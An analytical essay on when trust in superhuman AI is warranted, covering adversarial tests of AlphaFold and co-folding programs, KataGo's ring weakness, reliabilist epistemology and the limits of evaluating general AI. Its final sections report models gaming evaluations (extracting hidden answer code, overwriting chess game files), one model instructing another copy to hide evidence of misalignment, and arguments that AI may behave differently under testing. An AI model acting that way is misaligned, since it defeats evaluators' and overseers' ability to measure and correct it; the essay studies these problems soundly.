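Researchers can test AlphaFold without measuring a structure if they know how changing the input should affect its prediction. Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines this way, using pairs of positions that must have the same value. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, instead made changes that should have ruined the structure. They replaced 5% to 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins with unsuitable ones, such as large, water-loving residues in place of small, oily ones. They concentrated on the middle of the chain, which is more likely to be in the protein's core.

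AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, single-chain proteins still averaged a TM-score above 0.5. TM-score measures structural similarity from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more means the same fold. AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score fell only from 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, and users commonly treat anything above 0.6 as high confidence. The results were similar whether or not AlphaFold's training data had included relatives of the proteins.

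The likely cause is the sequence alignment. When 40% of a protein's residues are replaced, a database search still finds the same relatives. Natural proteins that are 60% identical nearly always share a fold, so AlphaFold predicts the same fold. But evolution removes mutations that wreck natural proteins, and the artificial sequences had not been through that selection. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, was much more sensitive to the mutations, though it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

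Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, but many would probably not fold at all. AlphaFold always outputs a structure, so it can only indicate a failure to fold through lower confidence scores. Its persistently high scores are therefore better evidence of a fault than the unchanged predicted structures are.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) describes an earlier study that found the opposite fault in AlphaFold 2. A computer searched for small mutations that changed the predicted structure as much as possible, using only substitutions between amino acids that commonly replace each other in evolution. These substitutions should have left the real structure nearly unchanged, but the search found sequences for which AlphaFold 2's predictions changed drastically. As with KataGo, a deliberate search found failures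 that ordinary use would seldom produce.

AlphaFold 2 has evidently learned something general about which structures suit which sequences, although other inputs can outweigh it. In an experiment that Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe, researchers withheld the alignment and gave the network candidate structures of varying accuracy for each protein. Its confidence ranked them in nearly the same order as their accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. Read and colleagues' conclusion that programs like AlphaFold "know almost nothing about physics and chemistry" may therefore go too far.

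Feldman and colleagues also criticise the confidence scores on unmutated proteins. AlphaFold usually produces five candidates, and the one with the highest score was the best only 16% to 35% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The five were usually almost identical, so a wrong choice lowered the TM-score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average, though by 0.17 in the worst cases. The researchers also found that AlphaFold 3 gave higher confidence scores when its training data included a protein of similar shape. This alone isn't a fault, since the scores should be higher for familiar shapes if AlphaFold predicts them more accurately.

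### Ligands that stay where they no longer fit

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together, which is called co-folding. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions without the binding site as input, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. A program could do this by modeling how the atoms attract and repel each other, or by reproducing where similar ligands sit in similar proteins from its training data.

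To tell these apart, Masters and colleagues altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, and positively charged residues in the enzyme hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP, in three ways:

- with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so that nothing grips the ATP
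- with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills up the pocket
- with residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity

AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding programs predicted structures for the altered sequences. With glycine, all four left the ATP roughly where it had been. With phenylalanine, some shifted it, but two left it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The programs also kept the ATP in the original site when the replacement residues had properties opposite to the originals.

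Physics-based simulations confirmed that most of these predictions were wrong. The ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal enzyme and never in the second and third versions. In the glycine version it stayed bound 42% of the time because it could still bind to the backbone, so that prediction isn't clearly wrong.

The team then repeated all three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When its confidence was above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put between 42% and 52% of the ligands in the same place. AlphaFold 3 did respond to some changes in the ligand. It gradually moved a sugar out of its pocket as the researchers attached more small chemical groups to the sugar, though the simulations suggested that two groups were enough to prevent nearly all binding.

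### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

Drug designers rarely replace a whole binding site, so they may care more about how co-folding programs perform on real complexes that differ from the training data. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 struggled with new binding poses. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, Runs N' Poses, with 2,600 complexes published after the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs.

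Each complex was matched to the most similar one in the training data. Similarity is the product of two scores, one for how much of the binding pocket the two complexes share and one for how well their ligands overlap in position and chemical features. If two complexes share 90% of the pocket and their ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 0.9 × 50 = 45 out of 100.

All four programs became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket, even in the less familiar complexes, but placed the ligand wrongly inside it. Cofactors, small molecules that many different proteins use, were a partial exception, probably because the training data include them in many settings.

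An average over all the complexes would hide much of this. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, the test's download page, lists 2,073 complexes after leaving out the most common ligands. Of these, 1,470 have a similarity of 50 or more and only 76 have one below 20.

More training data didn't remove the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures, which included close matches for more of the test complexes, but it was no better on those without close matches. Another program, Boltz-1x, uses physical rules to push overlapping atoms apart as it builds a structure. Its predictions looked more realistic, but it placed no more ligands correctly. In the blog post *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Pat Walters notes the same decline in the developers' own results for two newer programs, PEARL and OpenFold3-preview. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide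 pose prediction* (2026), which tests short protein chains as ligands, co-folding did substantially worse on unfamiliar complexes. An older physics-based program did better on those complexes, though it did not have to predict how the protein changes shape on binding.

The best evidence on the other side is *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026). During a search for antiviral drugs, the team had measured hundreds of unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of 489 ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy didn't depend noticeably on whether its training data contained a chemically similar ligand for the same protein.

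This result is compatible with Runs N' Poses. Up to 326 of the laboratory's other Mac1 structures were public before the programs' training data ended, so the pocket was not new to them. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues instead compared how ligands sit in the pocket, and found some chemically different ligands that sit in almost the same way. AlphaFold 3 can therefore be very useful to a company adding one more ligand to a long series, but much less reliable for a pocket nobody has studied.

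AlphaFold 3 missed unusual shapes even in Mac1, a familiar protein. Some ligands push a loop of the protein about 8 ångströms aside, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this movement in none of the 20 cases, though it often still placed the ligand correctly. Its confidence in the ligand's position was fairly informative. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, it assigned higher confidence to the correct one about 76% of the time.

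### Using a prediction as a hypothesis

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the details by experiment. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the use. An error of 1.1 ångströms hardly matters to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins whose structures differ by 2 or 3 ångströms, but it could spoil an attempt to fit a drug into a pocket.

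Crystallographers check AlphaFold's predictions against X-ray data as part of their ordinary work. In an earlier study of the same 215 structures, 208 of the predictions were good enough to use as starting models, and the X-ray data then showed where each one needed correcting.

Other biologists use a prediction to decide which experiment to do. One group wanted to know how midnolin, a human protein, captures other proteins for destruction. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a short strand of the target protein. The researchers altered or deleted that strand in several targets, and midnolin no longer bound them. Their conclusion is based on that experiment, so it would hold even if AlphaFold had misplaced some side chains.

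When an experiment is too expensive, Masters and colleagues suggest looking for overlapping atoms, repeating the prediction with different random starting points and slightly altered inputs, and running a physical simulation. Feldman and colleagues advise protein designers to compare AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold. Agreement between AlphaFold 3 and the programs modelled on it is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because they share a design and were trained on the same public archive.

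These checks are of little help when a protein needs a metal ion, a cofactor or a chemical modification that no one expected. Experiments sometimes reveal such a need. Read and colleagues wrote their editorial partly because they had heard that some scientists reviewing grants and papers believed AlphaFold had made such experiments redundant.

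## What made trust in results reasonable, and when it failed

The reviewers who thought AlphaFold had made experiments redundant had good evidence that it predicts protein structures better than earlier programs. That evidence doesn't show that a biologist can skip checking a particular prediction. People often treat three separate claims about a superhuman narrow system as one:

- The system is stronger than human experts.
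- People can rely on its individual outputs.
- It has no cheap failures, meaning that nobody can make it fail badly with little effort.

### What evidence each claim needs

To show that a system is stronger than experts, testers need enough matches or blind tests on ordinary cases, under conditions both sides accept. *And the winner is…Alphafold!* (Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier, 2025) describes AlphaFold as part of a way of doing science "based on winning contests". But a contest only ranks the competitors, so the winner may still do badly, as happened in CASP's RNA category in 2024.

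To rely on an individual output, a user needs to know how often the system is right about similar inputs. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *AI is changing science* reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, thinks trust begins with testing, which includes knowing what the developers held out of the training data. The error rate must also be for the fact the user needs. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 7% of AlphaFold's reasonably confident side chains were clearly incompatible with X-ray data. Suppose 11 such side chains surround a drug molecule. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 are compatible would be

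0.93¹¹ ≈ 0.45

A biologist could then reasonably trust any one of these side chains but not the whole pocket. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more pockets entirely right than if errors were independent, but we can't tell how many from the error rate for single side chains.

Showing that a system has no failures that are easy to find requires a proof or an exact calculation, as in checkers and limit hold'em. Without one, the best evidence is that capable people with a private copy of the system and plenty of computing power tried to make it fail and couldn't. Even then, they can report only how much effort and computing power they used without success, and someone else may find a method that needs less.

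A system can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. KataGo was stronger than professional Go players but had a weakness that was easy to exploit. Someone who played checkers using only the stored proof would never lose, but might only draw with a beginner whom any expert would beat.

### How the cases differ

| | Ground truth | Speed and cost | Who looks for failures | Does use resemble testing? | Does the system signal its errors? | Cost of an error |
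|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Rules; tablebases for positions with few pieces | Instant and almost free | Developers, puzzle composers, researchers | Mostly, but less so for fortresses and composed puzzles | Sometimes, when the score changes after the recommended move | A lost game or a bad lesson |
| Go programs | Rules, which settle only the result of the game | Instant and almost free | Hardly anyone before 2022; research teams since | Yes in ordinary games, no against someone using a known attack | Not for rings, where KataGo stayed confident until just before the capture | A lost game or a bad lesson |
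| Poker programs | Rules; exact exploitability for limit hold'em | Instant for one hand, but averaging out luck takes many thousands | Researchers with access to the program's strategy | Only if opponents don't look for weaknesses | No; luck hides small losses for a long time | Money, when people play for it |
| AlphaFold | Measured structures | Often months for one protein, and expensive | Several research teams | Mostly for single natural proteins, less for unfamiliar complexes and altered sequences | Usually, through its confidence scores, with serious exceptions | Wasted experiments or a failed drug design |

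Go players could check KataGo's judgments quickly and easily by playing out games, but they still missed its errors about rings of stones because almost nobody tried to build them. Biologists wait much longer for experimental results, but they know a good deal about where AlphaFold fails because each measurement gives more detail than the result of a game and several teams have deliberately looked for errors.

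Trust was also reasonable in many cases because mistakes cost little. Suppose a user thinks an output has probability *p* of being wrong, acting on a wrong output would cost her *L*, and a check that always catches the error costs *C*. Checking is worthwhile on average if

*p* · *L* > *C*

Suppose a chemist thinks a predicted pocket has a 50% chance of being wrong. Designing a drug for the wrong pocket would waste 12 months, so her expected loss is six months. A laboratory could measure the structure in three, so the measurement is justified. Her colleague wants to choose which residue to mutate first. If he has a 10% chance of wasting one month, his expected loss is only three days, so he should do the experiment without measuring the structure first.

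### Can a reliable process be enough?

Philosophers have asked how anyone can justify believing the result of a computation nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process opaque to people who can't access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Deep Blue's search was opaque in this sense, because nobody could have checked all its steps.

Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that people can justifiably believe the results of a reliable computer process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is much less likely to be followed by another.

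In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needn't know that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a varied set of models gives the same result
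- the history of earlier successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. They were writing about computer simulations, but Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general.

Suppose a Go teacher in early 2022 used KataGo to check whether a large ring of stones was safe, and KataGo wrongly evaluated it as safe. KataGo had an excellent record in ordinary games, people had used it for years without noticing this fault, and Leela Zero would probably have made the same mistake. The teacher could have corrected the mistake by counting the ring's liberties, which an amateur can do, even though the teacher's own knowledge was supposedly the weakest source.

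Durán and Formanek could reply that Leela Zero's agreement was never good evidence, because robustness analysis needs models that differ more than these two programs did. They also warn that a method that has worked in one domain may be unreliable in another. But it's not obvious that a ring of stones on an ordinary Go board belongs to another domain.

### Reliable for which inputs?

The process behind the teacher's belief can be described as asking KataGo about a Go position, which is reliable, or as asking it about a large ring of stones, which was unreliable. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

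The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a method's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, in situations linked to the one in question. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* discusses AI systems that are reliable over a large local range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. It argues that the full range is the wrong one for measuring reliability.

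KataGo's reliability depends on which positions are counted. Troublesome rings are so rare in ordinary games that they hardly affect its reliability there, but its reliability on rings alone was poor. The teacher in 2022 had no warning that rings needed separate treatment, so her trust was reasonable even though the answer was wrong. A teacher who knows about the attack should judge KataGo's answers about rings by its record on rings. Even with a repaired version, she should count the liberties or play out the capture before teaching its answer to a student.

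In a related objection, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop calling a program reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number to fit in the memory the program had reserved for it.

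Durán answers that people should first check whether an error is random. If it recurs in independent runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and they should ask which evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A record from one setting supports trust in another only if the methods and standards behind it also work there. For example, tests of a face-recognition program on bare faces are weak evidence of how well it recognizes people wearing masks.

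By this standard, KataGo's record in ordinary games doesn't support trusting its evaluations of rings, since it lost to the ring attack repeatedly. But Durán's test applies only after someone has recognised an error. Unlike a mask on a person's face, a ring gave KataGo's users no obvious sign that it differed from the positions the program handled well. The test can help users revise their trust after a failure, but it can't rule out other failures that are easy to trigger.

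### Structures nobody has measured

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism fails for AlphaFold's new predictions, because nobody can check a prediction against a structure that is still unknown. It accepts that AlphaFold is reliable in general, but argues that this doesn't give us knowledge about a particular protein, just as someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose.

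The paper nevertheless claims that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge. It also holds that an untested prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from a known theory, law or mechanism, but no human knows a general principle of protein folding. To keep both claims, the paper drops the requirement that some human have access to the principle. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist has in mind.

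This solution depends on AlphaFold having found such a principle, and the evidence for that is mixed. AlphaFold has learned something general about which structures suit which sequences, but a program that had found the principle of folding should have responded much more strongly to Feldman and colleagues' destructive mutations.

*Of opaque oracles* argues more simply, without appealing to a hidden principle, that scientists can depend on AlphaFold 2 if trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability for the relevant context. Song (2026) similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with other scientific products and communities, not just to a match between predictions and proteins.

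CASP's targets were unknown to the groups when they made their predictions, which weakens the objection that predictions of unknown structures can't be validated. So a biologist may rely on AlphaFold for the overall fold of an unmeasured natural protein if the prediction has a high confidence score and the protein resembles those in the blind tests. She has much less reason to rely on it for the details of an unfamiliar binding pocket, the effect of a mutation or the absence of a second fold. She should also be more careful about the overall fold if laboratories have tried and failed to measure the protein's structure, because CASP can't test predictions for such proteins.

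A researcher's next step depends less on whether she "knows" the structure than on how likely the prediction is to be wrong and how serious the consequences would be. AlphaFold's confidence scores help her estimate the chance of error, whereas nothing on a lottery ticket helps its owner estimate his chance of winning.

### Using a prediction to find an idea

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that people's reasons for trusting deep learning can't be reduced to their reasons for trusting either instruments or experts. But he thinks scientists can often do without such trust, because they can use an opaque model to find a hypothesis and then justify it by other means.

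One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature, and they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to its accuracy and used them to form a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they refined the conjecture and proved it, and the proof does not depend on the network's accuracy.

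Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) analyse how a model can make an idea worth pursuing by increasing the expected value of the research or reducing its expected cost. AlphaFold reduced the cost for the biologists studying midnolin, because they could use its predictions to choose which part of the target proteins to alter.

It is less clear how often biologists work this way. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* claims that most users take AlphaFold's structures at face value. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that experimenters still determine structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, and that researchers seem to use predictions in this work. Basic research on proteins with no previous structural information rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had a structure. These findings are compatible with the claim about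 users, because laboratories may determine about as many structures as before while other biologists rely on predictions for proteins that nobody has measured.

Using predictions only as hypotheses prevents a wrong prediction from becoming an accepted result, but it doesn't help with ideas the program fails to suggest. If a protein has two folds and AlphaFold predicts only one, a biologist may never plan the experiment that would reveal the other.

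The Go teacher can also treat KataGo's evaluations as suggestions. She can often justify one about a ring herself by reading out the moves that lead to a capture, since these may be forced. She can't do this for an opening whose consequences appear a hundred moves later, so for that she still has to rely on KataGo's record.

### When to set one's own judgment aside

A user who disagrees with a stronger system has to decide how much weight to give her own reasons. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy makes an AI system a genuine expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a similar objection in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They argue that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both an expert and an instrument. Neither label settles what the user should do when she disagrees with the system.

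One view Lange (2025) considers in *Epistemic Deference to AI* is that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is based on the system's track record. If the system is right more often than the user, mixing in her own judgment will tend to make her less accurate.

Lange prefers to count the system's output as one reason among others. He thinks a user should withhold or reconsider her trust when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the system's output plausibly does not reflect. Otherwise, he thinks she should defer to the system.

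These conditions work well for rings of stones in Go. A teacher who knows about the attack has evidence of recurring errors, and one who has never heard of it could still count the liberties and find a reason to doubt KataGo. She would be ignoring that count if she let KataGo's evaluation replace her own reasons. Under the same conditions, a biologist should be careful with AlphaFold 2 when she knows that a protein needs a metal ion that she can't give the program as input.

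Lange worries that AI systems fail without the hesitation or self-doubt that would alert users. KataGo's misplaced confidence about rings of stones is an example, but AlphaFold's low confidence scores for disordered regions do give users a useful warning.

The condition about overlooked evidence is hard to apply, because almost anyone who disagrees with a stronger system can believe she noticed something it missed. The professionals who disliked AlphaGo's move 37 had reasons, and they were probably wrong. An objection deserves more weight if the user can check it without relying on her own intuition or the system's verdict. The teacher can do this by playing out the capture and seeing whose stones come off the board. The professionals had no similar way to test whether a stone on the fifth line was a mistake.

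## Does the record carry over to AI whose work people cannot score?

The professionals in Seoul found out who won within a few hours. Companies are now building general AI systems that write software, do research and give advice, and much of this work has no final score. A plan to protect a bank from hackers may look sound until someone breaks in. If these systems come to do such work better than any expert, people will need a reason to trust them, and a record of good results may be hard to get.

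### The case against learning from results

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that trial and error won't work for AI that far outperforms people at everything. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone. Tests on weaker systems would not show whether a more powerful one is safe, since a system may behave well only because it is too weak to take control.

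A fuller version of the argument has three premises:

- People can't quickly find out whether the system's work is good.
- Some of its errors can't be undone.
- The system may behave differently when people test it.

A general AI system's aims may also be uncertain. Yudkowsky's passenger knew where his driver wanted to go, and chess players know that Stockfish plays to win, but nobody can be as sure what a general system will pursue outside its training.

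Wang and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion from their attack on KataGo. KataGo had seemed an unusually hard target, so they took their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable too. They warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars "could have dire consequences". Their conclusion rests on the finding that high average strength doesn't guarantee worst-case reliability, whatever a system's goals are.

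### Errors in the answer key

Testers can work around the lack of ground truth by asking questions whose answers they already know. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, but a computer can check a model's answer against the key immediately.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems, removed another 12 and kept 338:

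Problems before the update = 338 + 12 = 350

Share with errors = (135 + 12)/350 = 42%

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. The true rate was at least four times the assumed one. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a technology consultancy, reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. The old scores were therefore a better guide to which model was stronger than to how much mathematics any of them could do.

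Strong models can help testers find such errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer key is wrong for 10 problems out of 100. A model that solves half of the problems will disagree with the key on about 45 of the 90 answers that are right and on all 10 that are wrong, so about 18% of the disagreements come from errors in the key. For a model that solves 95% of the problems, the figure is about 69%. An expert still has to work out whether the model or the key is right each time, and this method would miss any mistake that the two share.

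### Models that cheat on the test

A correct answer key is not enough if the system can get at it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

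GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate versions of its work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The result depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
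|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. Depending on this choice, the tester could conclude that the tasks are beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly at it.

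A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underrate the model and counting it as a success may overrate it. When METR discarded these attempts, it lost its data on several informative long tasks. The two higher estimates also extend far beyond its longest tasks, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The wording of the tasks may have encouraged some of the cheating, so the cheating rate doesn't measure only the model's dishonesty.

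Even chess results can be hard to interpret when general models play. Fortune (2025) reported that the research group Palisade told several models to play Black against a chess engine and let them type commands into the computer. Many used Stockfish to choose their moves or overwrote the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did so readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed prompting. Winning this way does not show how well the model plays. AlphaZero could choose only among legal moves, so its testers did not have to consider this possibility.

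### Checking can be easier than producing

Defenders of testing can reply that people often recognise a good answer they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A general AI could do the difficult part of a task and supply the evidence people need to check it.

Mathematics provides the best support for this reply. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. There is no answer key, so a model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. With a budget of $300 a problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The four other models solved none. Testers didn't need to judge the failed attempts, since none produced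 a proof that passed.

Without such a check, even the developer may not know whether a proof is right. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected one it had been confident about.

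The problem became much larger on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that a single sign error affected all three and OpenAI revised 14 others.

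These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people had read the rest. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. He worried mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

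Reading the proofs is not always practical. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A computer can check a proof written in Lean even if no human can follow it.

Selective reporting also can't make a valid proof wrong. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures, which matter to anyone estimating how often the model succeeds.

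### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Epoch AI had an AI translate the statements of 18 of the 68 Erdős problems into Lean, and was still looking for more experts to review the translations.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but if he is right, the code doesn't verify the argument mathematicians had been trying to understand.

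A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the theory's mathematical existence, which it described as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description excludes this kind unless the solver also establishes other properties of the theory. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says the physicists who assessed the proof mainly checked whether the code matched the plain-language claims. If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is correct.

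Checking can also take a lot of work. Formalising an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about an Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the proof relied on an earlier theorem that nobody had formalised. For Navier–Stokes, though, OpenAI says the model took 88 hours to find the solution and only 17 more to formalise and verify it.

Most questions people would ask a general AI can't be written as theorems. To prove that a new drug policy will save lives, someone would first have to describe doctors, patients and smugglers in exact terms, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

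### Chess advice from liars

People usually have to judge advice without a proof. Yudkowsky suggested a small experiment to test whether they can do this when some advisers are lying. A weak chess player would receive advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. The experiment was meant to imitate researchers who ask AI systems for help without knowing which systems are honest.

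*Deception Chess*, a report by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game, in which Alex played against the engine Komodo 12. Zane estimated Alex's strength at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and the engine's at 1200 to 1300. The advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Alex had about three hours to discuss moves with all of them online.

Alex won. By the Elo formula, he would normally score only 5% to 15% against Komodo, so the advice probably helped, though Komodo also gave away several pawns. But he was 70% confident that the wrong adviser was honest. He had mostly judged the moves instead of the people, and he found comparing suggested moves much easier than thinking of good ones himself. This supports the reply that checking work is easier than producing it.

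The details are less encouraging. At move 21 Zane sincerely recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, one of the liars, thought this was the best move and made up a worry that the queen could get trapped there. Alex believed him and played something else. An engine later showed that the queen could indeed have been trapped, so Aphyer had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. At move 30 Zane suggested a sound pawn move, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust and then betray him, but Komodo's position collapsed before he could.

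In the second game, the player was new to chess and much weaker than his advisers, and he lost. With time running out, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder, and his opponent took his queen on the next move. He was also confused about chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show why his advice was better.

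Zane never organised a third game. With one win in two games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and the two games differed in too many ways to show that the wider skill gap caused the loss.

A prospective participant suggested that a player with enough time could ask two advisers who disagreed to play out the position against each other. This would be a small-scale test of their advice by its outcome. Another objected that testing a real-world plan this way would mean carrying it out.

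### Relying on what nobody understands

A different reply is that people already depend on much that they can't check or understand. Hospital managers can't judge most of what their surgeons do, and they know that surgeons may behave better when watched. So they limit what each surgeon may do, ask for second opinions, investigate bad outcomes and dismiss those who cheat. Companies could treat AI systems in much the same way, without understanding the neural networks inside them or verifying every output.

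Random audits show how far this can go. If an auditor thoroughly checks 5% of a system's outputs, chosen at random, and 59 of the outputs are bad, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only one output is bad, the chance of catching it is 5%. Audits therefore work well against a system that keeps making errors, but poorly against a single error that does irreparable damage.

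Second opinions are less useful if the systems share a weakness, as KataGo and Leela Zero did. Systems might also help each other hide misconduct. METR says the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hospitals can rely on a second surgeon partly because the second is not a copy of the first.

### Is Go a special case?

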